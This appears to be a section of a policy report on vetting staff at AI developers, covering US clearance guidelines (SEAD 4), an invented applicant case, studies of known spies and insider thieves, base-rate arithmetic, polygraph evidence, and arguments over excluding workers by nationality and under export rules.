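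An ordinary corporate check is closest to the baseline standard. *Conducting Background Checks in the Corporate Security Environment* describes the traditional version as consisting of criminal history, employment verification and references. Neither that version nor the Counter Terrorist Check includes a credit search, so an applicant could pass either without being asked about serious debts.

### The thirteen American guidelines

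In the United States, the officials who decide on security clearances, called adjudicators, evaluate the facts from a background check using *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (SEAD 4), issued in 2017 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive covers government employees, contractors and consultants who need access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. It does not govern a private developer's ordinary hiring, although Just Security proposes that AI companies adapt it for their most sensitive roles.

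ODNI sorts the relevant facts under thirteen guidelines. For each guideline, it lists conditions that could raise a concern and others that could mitigate it. The table gives one example of each.

| Guideline | A fact that raises concern | A fact that mitigates it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | She supported a group that uses violence against the government | She did not know its aims and left on learning them |
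| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad gives somebody a means of pressure | The relative's position makes a conflict of loyalty unlikely |
| C. Foreign preference | She hid a foreign passport | Her second citizenship comes only from birth or parentage, with no sign of foreign preference |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Her conduct exposes her to blackmail | Nobody could now use it against her |
| E. Personal conduct | She lied on a security form | She promptly corrected it before anyone confronted her |
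| F. Financial considerations | She does not pay her debts | Illness caused them and she acted responsibly |
| G. Alcohol consumption | She drove while drunk | She completed treatment and has changed her drinking |
| H. Drug involvement | She used an illegal drug | She used it once, long ago |
| I. Psychological conditions | She abandoned treatment for a condition that may impair her judgment | Treatment controls the condition and she keeps to it |
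| J. Criminal conduct | Credible evidence links her to a crime, even without a charge | She has a good record since and has made restitution |
| K. Handling protected information | She kept protected files on an unauthorised device | It was an isolated accident, which she promptly reported, and nothing leaked |
| L. Outside activities | She works for a foreign organisation | Security staff find no conflict, or she stops when told of one |
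| M. Use of information technology | She entered a computer system without permission | It happened long ago and is unlikely to recur |

Guideline M could count against some very good red teamers, who may have learned their trade by breaking into systems as teenagers. The adjudicator would consider how old they were, how serious the intrusion was and how long ago it happened.

ODNI calls this weighing the "whole-person concept". The adjudicator must consider all available, reliable information, favourable and unfavourable, and judge each case on its merits. Besides age, seriousness and recency, the factors include motive, whether the person acted voluntarily, whether anyone could exploit the conduct, and how likely it is to recur. The adjudicator has no scoring formula, and ODNI describes the result as a common-sense judgment.

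An agency may grant access only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and it must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A single serious fact can be enough for refusal, and an agency may stop investigating once it has reliable, disqualifying information. But ODNI bars adjudicators from counting sexual orientation against anyone or drawing a negative conclusion solely from mental health counselling. They also may not act solely on the technical reading of a polygraph, a machine that records bodily reactions during questioning.

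### Foreign ties, money and honesty

Under the foreign influence guideline, a relative or friend abroad is a concern only if the connection could divide the applicant's loyalties or give somebody a way to manipulate or pressure her. The adjudicator considers the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for their secrets. Other possible concerns are substantial property or business interests in that country, a housemate of any nationality who creates a heightened risk of manipulation or pressure, an undisclosed association with a foreign government, and signs that foreigners are trying to make the applicant easier to exploit.

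Several facts can reduce the concern. Contact may be casual and infrequent, or an investment too small to be used to pressure the applicant. She may have promptly reported any approach, or have such deep ties to the United States that officials can expect her to put its interests first. For much of this, the adjudicator must predict how she would act in a conflict that has not arisen and may never arise.

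Foreign preference concerns what a person has done for another country, or as its citizen. Examples are taking a post in a foreign government or army, failing to use a US passport when entering or leaving the United States, and acting for foreign interests against American ones. ODNI lists applying for another citizenship as a possible concern, but says that acquiring one is not disqualifying without an objective sign of conflict or concealment. It can help if a person is willing to renounce the other citizenship, or used its privileges only before becoming American.

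ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) called the directive a major policy shift because it allowed clearance holders throughout the government to keep foreign passports. In *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017), which reprints the guidelines, the Department of Energy said it did not expect the revisions to change its decisions.

Financial considerations include debt, unexplained wealth, unpaid taxes, fraud and hidden gambling losses. According to ODNI, debt may reflect poor self-control or a disregard for rules, and someone who is overextended is more likely to do something illegal to raise money. Unexplained wealth matters because it may come from crime, including espionage.

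ODNI sets no amount at which a debt becomes disqualifying. The cause of the debt and what the person has done since matter more than its size. A job loss, divorce or medical emergency can mitigate the concern if the person acted responsibly, and so can a repayment plan they are keeping to or a documented dispute over the debt. A legal source resolves concerns about unexplained wealth. This part of the guideline may be less revealing at an AI company than in government, because engineers can become rich through ordinary share grants.

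The personal conduct guideline covers honesty, judgment and obedience to rules. An evaluator who had leaked a previous client's test results or broken a written promise to an employer would raise a concern here. An adjudicator can also combine several minor problems, none of which would justify refusal alone, if together they suggest that the person may not protect sensitive information. This is useful when someone has a long record of small evasions, but it leaves much to the adjudicator's impression. Evidence from an unreliable source counts for less, as does a trivial or very old offence.

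### Why concealment can matter more than the fact

ODNI states that most of the facts in the guidelines "may be" disqualifying, but that refusing to cooperate or to give full and truthful answers will "normally" lead to an unfavourable decision. Few other provisions are as strict, though a separate statute bars current users of illegal drugs and allows no waiver.

An applicant's lie can count against her more than the fact it hides. The process depends on people supplying information about themselves, so an adjudicator who catches her in one lie has to question all the answers that nobody can verify. An intelligence service may also be able to use a secret to coerce her. If her employer already knows about an affair or a debt, the threat to reveal it loses much of its force. A lie on a security form is also recent evidence of whether she can be trusted with information, whereas the fact she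 hid may be decades old.

People leave things out for reasons unrelated to espionage. They may be ashamed, misread a badly worded question, or follow poor advice from a lawyer. Adjudicators therefore have to ask whether an omission was deliberate. ODNI accepts bad legal advice as mitigation if the applicant cooperates fully once she learns what she must disclose.

A background check can catch a lie only if the lie conflicts with other evidence. A trained spy might truthfully declare every relative and bank account and omit only her arrangement with a foreign intelligence service.

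### An invented case

Irena is an invented evaluator. A developer that has adopted SEAD 4 as its own policy wants her to test an unreleased model's ability to break into computer networks, using a version with its refusals removed. She has disclosed that she owes $90,000 and that her brother works in the foreign ministry of the country where they grew up. For the past year, a consultancy in a third country has paid her $2,500 a month for advice on how companies test AI models. When the form asked about outside work, she wrote "none", but an investigator found the payments in her bank statements.

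Irena's debt may be the easiest problem, though it looks serious. Most of it came from her mother's medical treatment, and Irena has kept to a repayment plan for fourteen months. Both facts mitigate the concern. The same sum would be much more concerning if she had borrowed it to gamble and hidden the losses.

Irena's brother raises a question of foreign influence. She can't claim their contact is casual, because they speak every week. The adjudicator would want to know whether he issues visas or handles technology policy, and whether his government has a record of seeking American secrets or pressing officials' families for help. Irena's long-standing ties to the United States count in her favour. So does her openness, because the developer can now agree with her on what to do if anyone makes a request through him. If the answers to the adjudicator's questions are reassuring, her brother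 is not a good reason to refuse her.

The advisory post is the main problem. It is outside work for a foreign organisation (guideline L) and an undisclosed foreign association (guideline B), and she left it off a security form (guideline E). If she told the consultancy about a previous client's unpublished methods, guideline K also applies.

Irena says she thought "work" meant employment. The adjudicator can test this against the wording of the form, her tax return and the contract. If she declared the income to the tax authorities, she was probably not trying to hide it from everyone. A clause requiring her to keep the arrangement secret from employers would suggest that she meant to hide it. Giving up the post would mitigate the conflict of interest but would not undo the omission. It would have counted strongly in her favour if she had corrected the form before the investigator raised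 the payments.

The adjudicator also needs to know who the consultancy's clients are. If one of them is her brother's ministry, the foreign government that employs her brother is also paying her for information about her field at a time when she needs money. If nobody can identify the clients, that counts against her under the rule about doubt.

ODNI allows several decisions short of refusal:

- **Approval with a warning** suits information that is not serious enough to justify refusal. It would fit if the form was ambiguous and the consultancy harmless.
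- **Approval with conditions** suits a concern that the applicant can only partly mitigate. Irena might have to leave the post, submit regular financial statements, accept extra monitoring and work with restricted access.
- **A waiver** allows access despite a substantial problem, but only when the benefit clearly outweighs the concern. Being the best available tester would probably not be enough.
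- **A deviation** covers a significant gap in the investigation, such as six months or more of the past five years that nobody could check. It would not excuse a lie.

The developer can also delay its decision while it asks about the clients. If Irena already has access, the developer could suspend it in the meantime. If the omission proves careless and the clients are ordinary businesses, granting access with conditions seems best. If she hid the post deliberately, the developer would normally refuse access under the guidelines, even if the consultancy is harmless.

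### Appeal and renewal

An applicant may be able to show that the checker confused her with someone else, or missed a document that explains the problem. In SEAD 4, ODNI requires agencies to offer at least the review proceedings available under an existing executive order, but the directive creates no right she could enforce in court. American defence contractors have had a separate review programme for decades, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which now uses the directive's 2017 guidelines. An AI developer that borrows SEAD 4 would have to set up its own appeals process.

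An appeal is of limited use to people who do not know why they lost access. In January 2026 the US Air Force ended in-person and online hearings for people appealing against exclusion from its most restricted programmes. According to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals*, officials still review the documents, and the Air Force says the change saves time and money. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who handles such cases, told the paper that employees sometimes have to guess why they were excluded.

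Approval does not last indefinitely either. Britain formally reviews clearances after a set number of years, and earlier if a particular risk appears. The United States has moved its defence contractors to continuous vetting, run by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) describes a May 2026 change that replaced periodic reinvestigation with automated record checks and a fresh questionnaire every five years.

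An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) says the agency is trying to use AI for very small decisions, which it then puts before a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The claim that AI is cutting checks from months to hours is the agency's own. By September, contractors were pressing for figures on how DCSA manages and resolves continuous vetting alerts (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*).

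Automated checks are good at finding new entries in the records they search, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan. They would not reveal that Irena's brother had moved from the visa office to a job working with his country's intelligence service. The developer would probably learn that only if Irena reported it.

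## How well background signals predict betrayal

A background signal is useful if it is more common among people who later betray a project than among people who don't. Researchers have studied known spies for decades, mostly through court cases and press reports. They know far less about how often loyal staff also have debts, foreign friends and grievances.

### What studies of known spies found

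The longest-running series comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1986 after learning that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had been spying for twenty years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage or a related offence. Coders used open sources to judge each person's strongest motive. The table groups people by when they began.

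| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Share of all 209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 49% |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 25% |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13% |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9% |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States, and ingratiation means wanting to please or help somebody. Most of the recent offenders had more than one motive. Including minor motives, 37 of the 67 (55%) acted partly for money, 30 (45%) partly from divided loyalties, 20 (30%) partly from a grievance and two (3%) partly under coercion. Herbig's summary gives lower figures, 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties, but those are shares of all recorded motives, not of offenders.

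Coercion is surprisingly rare, given how much vetting focuses on blackmail. But the sample is all American citizens, three-quarters of them born in the United States. Coercion might be more common at an AI company whose staff have parents living under an authoritarian government.

Background checks can also miss a spy's motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, ostensibly began spying to pay off $50,000 of debt, but he later said the money mattered because of what it showed about him. A credit report would have revealed the debt but not his fear of being a failure. Of the 50 recent offenders whose payment history is known, 34 received nothing, so bank statements would not have exposed them.

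*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), PERSEREC's later study, looks more directly at what a checker might have noticed. It examined 83 people convicted of crimes that involved removing Defense Department material without permission. It broke the thirteen American clearance guidelines into 75 specific disqualifying factors and looked for each one in the person's behaviour before arrest. Money was again the most common motive, but factors under the financial guideline were among the least common. The most common factors fell under foreign influence, foreign preference, personal conduct and handling protected information.

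Both results are less clear than they look. Newspapers rarely print a defendant's credit history, so some of these people may have had debts that the researchers never saw. Everybody in the sample had taken protected material, so some of the "handling" matches may only reflect the crime itself.

Jaros and colleagues had more confidence in a different set of signs, borrowed from work on preventing violence, including worrying remarks, planning and major life events. Of the 83 cases, 65 showed at least one of these signs. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told somebody outside the plot what they were doing, and in 32 cases other people noticed troubling behaviour before the arrest. Most of these signs would be little use in hiring, because they appear after someone has started the job.

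### When the intention forms

Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, concluded from 150 cases that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy. Jaros and colleagues likewise write that people rarely join an organisation meaning to harm it, which agrees with Martin and Mercer's account of insiders. About a quarter of the 150 had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. A hiring check cannot detect a crisis that happens years later, so Herbig and Wiskoff recommend devoting more of the vetting effort to reassessing people who already have access.

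Foreign services recruit only a minority of these people. Heuer reports in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75% of cleared Americans arrested for espionage over a twenty-year period had volunteered or joined a close American friend who had. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group.

In the same group, 29 of the 67 offenders had no clearance to review when they began. Over the whole period, such people most often obtained information through an accomplice who had access to it. Employers that vet their engineers do not normally vet the engineers' spouses.

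### Insiders in companies

Evidence about government spies applies only partly to people who steal from technology companies. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University keeps a database of insider cases, mostly from the private sector and public infrastructure, and CERT (2011) analysed 48 thefts of intellectual property in detail. According to an extract from *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* published by InformIT, the researchers had assumed that such thieves wanted money and found that they were "very wrong". The thieves took the material to a new job, to a business of their own, or to a foreign government or organisation, and very few stole it to sell.

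The contrast with PERSEREC's findings is partly a matter of definition, because somebody who founds a company on stolen designs presumably hopes to get rich. But the contrast does change what a checker should look for. Linwei Ding, who took Google's files while building his own start-up, fits CERT's pattern. In his case, an undeclared directorship would have been a better clue than an overdrawn account. CERT's researchers also found that system administrators, who usually have access to the most files, were not the biggest threat.

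### What caught offenders cannot show

All these studies count only offenders who were discovered, and they may be unusually careless. About a quarter of Herbig and Wiskoff's cases ended before the would-be spy had handed over anything, whereas all but one of the people recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information.

The counts also depend on what the authorities choose to pursue. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold rise in public cases during the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute. In Europe, a study of 70 people convicted of espionage between 2008 and 2024 found the most convictions in the Baltic states, particularly Estonia, according to a summary by Breached.company. Estonia may have more spies than its neighbours or be better at catching them. Companies also miss thefts. One firm in CERT's files learned of its loss only when it discovered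 a former employee selling a remarkably similar product at a trade show.

The second weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one condition or behaviour that the clearance guidelines treat as a concern. If 80% of loyal staff had also shown one, having one would not help distinguish the two groups. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that these concerns cannot predict espionage by themselves, because so many cleared people have them and so few commit espionage.

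Hindsight makes the problem worse. Investigators search a suspect's life much more thoroughly than anyone searches his colleagues'. After an arrest, even an ordinary job offer from the suspect's home country, like the one Abdulrahman Alfozan received, can look like a warning sign.

### The arithmetic of rare agents

When very few staff are agents of a foreign intelligence service, even a good signal will flag mostly harmless people. The share of flagged people who are agents depends on the signal's sensitivity (the share of agents it flags), its false-positive rate (the share of harmless people it flags), and the base rate (the share of all staff who are agents).

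If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, the chance that a flagged person is an agent is:

*P*(agent, given a flag) = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of staff who are agents and get flagged, and the denominator is the share who get flagged for any reason.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are agents, and its check flags 80% of agents and 5% of everyone else. These rates are invented and probably overstate the check's accuracy. The check would flag 4 of the 5 agents and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless people, so about 1.6% of those flagged (4 of 254) would be agents.

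The developer could then run a second check with the same rates. The result depends on whether the developer acts only when both checks flag a person or when either does.

| Rule | Agents flagged, on average | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4 of 5 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Both checks must flag | 3.2 of 5 | 12 | 20% |
| Either check may flag | 4.8 of 5 | 487 | 1% |

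If a developer requires both flags before suspecting someone, a suspect is far more likely to be an agent, at about 1 in 5, but the average number of missed agents rises from 1 to 1.8. Accepting either flag misses fewer agents but makes each suspect less likely to be an agent. Adding more checks of the same quality does not remove this trade-off.

The figures for two checks also assume that their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. An engineer who sends money to her parents abroad may raise concern in both her financial review and her foreign-contacts review, for the same innocent reason. If the second check flagged half of the harmless people flagged by the first, 125 of them would remain and only about 1 flag in 40 would be correct. Agents' results may also be linked, because a service that gives its candidate a spotless past has prepared her for both checks.

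Nobody knows the base rate of spies at an AI company. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) identified 1,485 spies who had targeted the government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. The Cato Institute, which published the study, puts this at about one person in 6.5 million a year. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have about one spy every 1,300 years. The rate at a frontier developer must be higher, since most Americans have no secrets worth stealing, but one agent per thousand staff is still a guess. If the company of 5,000 had one agent, about 1 flag in 300 would be correct. With fifty agents, it would be about 1 in 7.

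The same reasoning shows how much the missing comparison group matters. The invented check is 16 times as likely to flag an agent as a harmless person. Suppose instead that 80% of agents and 40% of loyal staff have something concerning in their past. Finding it would then only double the odds that someone is an agent, from about 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

### The polygraph

The polygraph is the most thoroughly studied attempt to improve on background signals, and it still has a place in plans for protecting AI. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) imagines a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in which some applicants would have to take a polygraph test.

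The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraph tests, focusing on screening at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. Its accuracy estimates came from 57 studies, most of them of low quality, in which people were tested about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. The tests distinguished lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder. An honest employee who is asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not be sure of the answer. Taking the test may also make her nervous, and nerves affect the same bodily responses as lying.

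The council illustrated the consequences with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it expected any real polygraph to be. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it to spare loyal employees, only 39 of them would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The second setting would classify more than 99.5% of people correctly, but that kind of accuracy figure means little, because passing everyone without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time.

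Polygraph practitioners object that volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose, and that the test works better on people with a real reason to fear it. The National Research Council found no convincing theory or clear evidence for this claim. It thought laboratory studies were more likely to overstate accuracy, because real examinations vary much more. It concluded that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal agency staff.

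A failed polygraph can lead investigators to a spy. Harold James Nicholson, a career CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. Herbig recounts that this result prompted surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances, and he was arrested in 1996. The case supports treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, but measuring the test's accuracy would also require knowing how many loyal officers failed it.

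### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of screening can reply that it is useful even if it doesn't identify spies, because it may discourage them from applying, deter staff from breaking rules, or lead people to admit things they would otherwise have hidden. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph probably has some value of this kind. The argument also applies to background checks. Someone dismissed for copying files may not apply if she expects a call to her old employer, and someone else may declare a debt because she assumes the checker will find it.

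An admission is also better evidence than a flag, because somebody can investigate it. If an evaluator says a consultancy paid him for test results, the developer can ask for the contract and emails.

However, the benefit depends on people believing that the check works, whether or not it does. The council warned that managers may believe it too, and then relax precautions that would have caught someone. Screening can also drive away skilled people who have nothing to hide but fear a false result. Deterrence is hard to measure because people who never apply leave no record of why. It should work best on opportunists, since a trained agent may know the published accuracy figures as well as the examiner does.

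### What a signal can justify

Weak evidence can be enough to justify a small step but not a drastic one. In the invented company, asking all 254 flagged people for an explanation might take an hour per person, while dismissing them would remove four agents and about 250 harmless colleagues.

Most background signals justify only asking the person about them. A debt, a gap in employment or a cousin in a foreign ministry is common enough among harmless people that it proves very little by itself. The person's answer may be much more useful if someone can check it. The National Research Council recommended treating a failed polygraph the same way, as a reason to investigate in detail and never as the basis for action against an employee.

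Restricting someone's access is reasonable when an important question remains open, or when a known fact creates a problem even if the person is honest. An evaluator whose wife is founding a rival testing firm has a conflict of interest even if he never tells her anything. A colleague who reports that officials have threatened her brother may need to stop handling the files they want, to protect her as much as the company. The restriction should cover only the material at issue and have a review date, because otherwise it can turn into a refusal that nobody has had to justify.

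Refusing someone access requires stronger grounds, normally proven conduct that the developer would find unacceptable in anyone with the same access, such as taking a former employer's files or deliberately lying about a foreign contact. Benjamin Bishop, an American defence contractor who gave secrets to a Chinese graduate student, hid their affair by changing her name to a man's on his disclosure forms. If security staff had discovered that lie, they could have withdrawn his access without predicting that he would commit espionage.

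Governments sometimes refuse clearance on weaker evidence. American clearance rules, for example, resolve doubt in favour of national security. A developer can adopt that standard for its most dangerous material, but it should accept that most of the people it rejects on thin evidence would never have harmed it.

### Whether a trained agent would pass

A trained agent would probably pass background vetting, because a foreign service can choose someone with nothing alarming in their past. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who went through screening and kept their clearances while they were already spying. They add that vetting was not designed to detect espionage in progress.

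Cuba's intelligence service recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington, and she then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In March 1985 the two women flew to Madrid, collected false passports and travelled through Prague to Cuba for training, which included practice polygraphs. Montes later became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and reported to the Cubans for 17 years. An investigator who examined Montes's real passport would presumably have found only a trip to Spain.

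People like Montes are rare among known spies, but they can do damage far out of proportion to their number. Records of known spies don't show how many others vetting has stopped, because an agent who fails to get the job commits no espionage there. Vetting may also force a foreign intelligence service to discard candidates with debts, convictions or obvious official ties, and to spend years preparing the ones it keeps. Studies of caught spies provide no way to estimate that burden.

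## Nationality and foreign ties as grounds for exclusion

Background checks can miss a trained agent and still flag many harmless people, so some officials would prefer a simpler rule barring citizens of certain countries from sensitive AI work. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials consider AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Officials have also suggested barring all foreign employees of American developers from frontier models. According to Just Security, which cites The Information, industry objections kept that idea out of an executive order in June 2026.

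### Citizenship, birthplace, family and present ties

An evaluator whom colleagues call "Chinese" may hold a Chinese passport, have been born in China, have parents there, or be paid by a Chinese institution. These facts often go together, but any of them can be true without the others. The four evaluators in the table are invented.

| Evaluator | Citizenship | Birthplace | Close family | Present ties to a foreign state |
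|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen | Canada | China | All in Toronto | None |
| Jun | China | China | Parents in China | None |
| Leila | United States | United States | Grandmother in Iran | None |
| Daniel | United States | United States | All in Ohio | A Chinese state laboratory pays him a monthly fee |

Only Daniel has a present obligation to a foreign state, and a rule based on citizenship, birthplace or family would not exclude him. A rule based on birthplace would exclude Wen, who has nobody in China for officials to threaten. Leila has always been American, but somebody could pressure her through her grandmother.

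People do not always choose their citizenship either. Iran considers the child of an Iranian father Iranian wherever the child is born, so Leila may have a second nationality she never applied for.

### The argument for exclusion

The argument for excluding people by nationality goes roughly as follows:

1. Some governments can compel their citizens to help an intelligence service, or can threaten relatives within their reach.
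2. One compelled person with deep access to an AI project could do grave harm.
3. No check can reliably find the people whom a government will compel.
4. A developer should therefore keep citizens of those countries away from deep access.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises only if exclusion prevents more harm than it causes and no less drastic measure would work as well. Much of the disagreement is about this unstated premise, though the other premises also have problems.

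China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the law most often cited as evidence that a state can compel its nationals to help its intelligence services. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited the law when they urged the US energy secretary to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories. Article 7 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights, but anyone relying on that protection would have to go to courts that answer to the Communist Party.

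The law is a weaker basis for a nationality rule than it first appears, because Chinese police cannot enforce it in San Francisco. To pressure Jun there, officials would need something within their reach, such as his parents or his next trip home. They could threaten a naturalised American's parents just as easily, and would not need a statute to do so. The law provides no basis for a rule about birthplace. China does not recognise dual nationality, and a citizen who settles abroad and takes another citizenship automatically loses the Chinese one, so Article 7 imposes no duty on Wen as a citizen.

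A defender of exclusion can reply that a country's citizens are still more exposed to pressure from its government on average, because they are more likely to have close family there, depend on its consulate for a passport, and may have to return if a visa runs out. That seems right, but citizenship is then only a rough guide to exposure. Nobody has good figures on how often governments exploit that exposure at American technology companies. Coercion was rare among the American spies Herbig studied, but that does not show it is rare among visa holders.

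The second premise, that of grave harm, is true of the few people who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards. It is much less plausible for a contractor who sees only a model's answers. So at most it supports keeping some people out of a few posts. It also applies to citizens, since weights that an American copies are just as useful to a foreign government.

**Unreliable checks.** The third premise is the strongest. If nobody has threatened Jun yet, even a perfect investigation of his past will find no threat. But citizenship is also a poor way to find agents. Suppose that 500 of the invented developer's 5,000 staff are Chinese citizens, including 3 of its 5 agents. Excluding all 500 would remove 3 agents and 497 harmless people, and leave 2 agents in place. About 1 exclusion in 167 would be correct.

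The case for exclusion is probably strongest when it applies to only a few posts. If this developer filled ten sensitive posts at random from its whole staff, the chance of appointing at least one agent would be about 1%. If it chose only from the 4,500 staff not subject to exclusion, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. That reduction might be worth having when the possible loss is a frontier model's weights, and the developer would still have plenty of people to choose from.

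However, the benefit depends heavily on how many of the agents are Chinese citizens. If only one of the five were, exclusion would reduce the chance only to about 0.9%. A foreign service could also respond to the rule by recruiting people with other passports, including Americans.

An employer can check a passport, which is a practical advantage over relying on a list of declared contacts. But an intelligence service that can find a recruit with no visible foreign contacts can also look for one whose nationality the employer accepts.

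### Talent and the China Initiative

Opponents of exclusion usually begin with the number of people it would affect. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. According to the same tracker, 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions.

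None of these figures is a count of foreign citizens. The first could include an American who studied at Oxford, and the others include people who have since become American. They also describe researchers in general, and the developers do not publish figures for their own staff. Still, they suggest that American companies could not exclude foreigners from all frontier work without losing many of their best people. China is recruiting the same researchers, so some of those whom an American developer turned away might join its competitors there.

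Closing only a dozen posts to foreign nationals would keep the loss of talent small, although an ambitious researcher may not join a company where she can never hold the most important jobs. Exclusion could also make the remaining foreign staff a greater risk, because treating loyal people as suspects is likely to leave some of them disgruntled. An employee would also have less reason to report a threat to his parents if he thought his passport already counted against him.

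The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows the risk of focusing investigations on ties to one country. Anming Hu, a Chinese-born engineering professor at the University of Tennessee and a naturalised Canadian, was arrested in 2020 and accused of hiding his work for a university in Beijing while he received NASA funding. He lost his job. His trial ended without a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him because no rational jury could have convicted him on the evidence. When the department ended the programme in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said it had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, though he had found no bias in their decisions.

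The programme's defenders could point to Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in November 2021 of plotting to steal aviation secrets. He had courted an engineer at GE Aviation by inviting him to give a talk in China. The threat was real, but Xu was exposed by evidence of his approach to a particular engineer. The two cases also concern prosecution, whereas an employer can refuse access without accusing anyone of a crime. A mistaken refusal is therefore less damaging than a mistaken arrest, but it is also less likely to come to light, because no judge will review the evidence.

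The case for a general ban on foreign staff is weak. The case for restricting a handful of posts is stronger, but the relevant risk is that somebody could put pressure on the person, and citizenship is only a rough proxy for that risk.

### Deemed exports

US export law already treats some foreign staff differently. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer can make this kind of export, known as a deemed export, by explaining a controlled design to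 a foreign colleague in the same office.

BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which dates from before 2013, says a company must apply for a licence for a deemed export if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one and no exception applies. The rule does not count American citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), or recognised refugees and asylum holders as foreign persons. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the rule would not have restricted what his employer showed him.

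The separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that the ITAR counts every citizenship a foreign person holds or has ever held, whereas the EAR counts only the latest. If Wen works in California on a visa, showing controlled civilian technology to her is an export to Canada. Showing military technical data to her is an export to both Canada and China, even though she is no longer a Chinese citizen.

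In some cases BIS also looks at present obligations. In its example, an Indian engineer used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, a US list of bodies subject to special export restrictions. An American company that hires him needs a licence only for technology that is controlled for India. But if he is on sabbatical from the listed organisation, he is still its employee, and BIS treats anything released to him as released to the organisation. The company then needs a licence even for technology that is not otherwise controlled for India. Where a foreign national's status is uncertain, BIS will also consider family, professional, financial and employment ties.

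Firms manage these duties with a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. When BIS requires a plan to support a licence application, it expects the plan to cover personnel screening, physical and information security, staff training, management commitment and self-evaluation.

### The contacts test in the arms rules

Section 126.18 of the ITAR comes closer to judging people by their contacts. It allows certain foreign companies, governments and international organisations to share unclassified American defence items with employees from third countries without asking the State Department each time. According to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, they qualify if the employees hold a security clearance from the host government, or if they have employees sign a non-disclosure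 agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as travel, a home, personal contacts or financial ties there. Nationality alone does not bar access, but the rule presumes a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China or one of several other countries.

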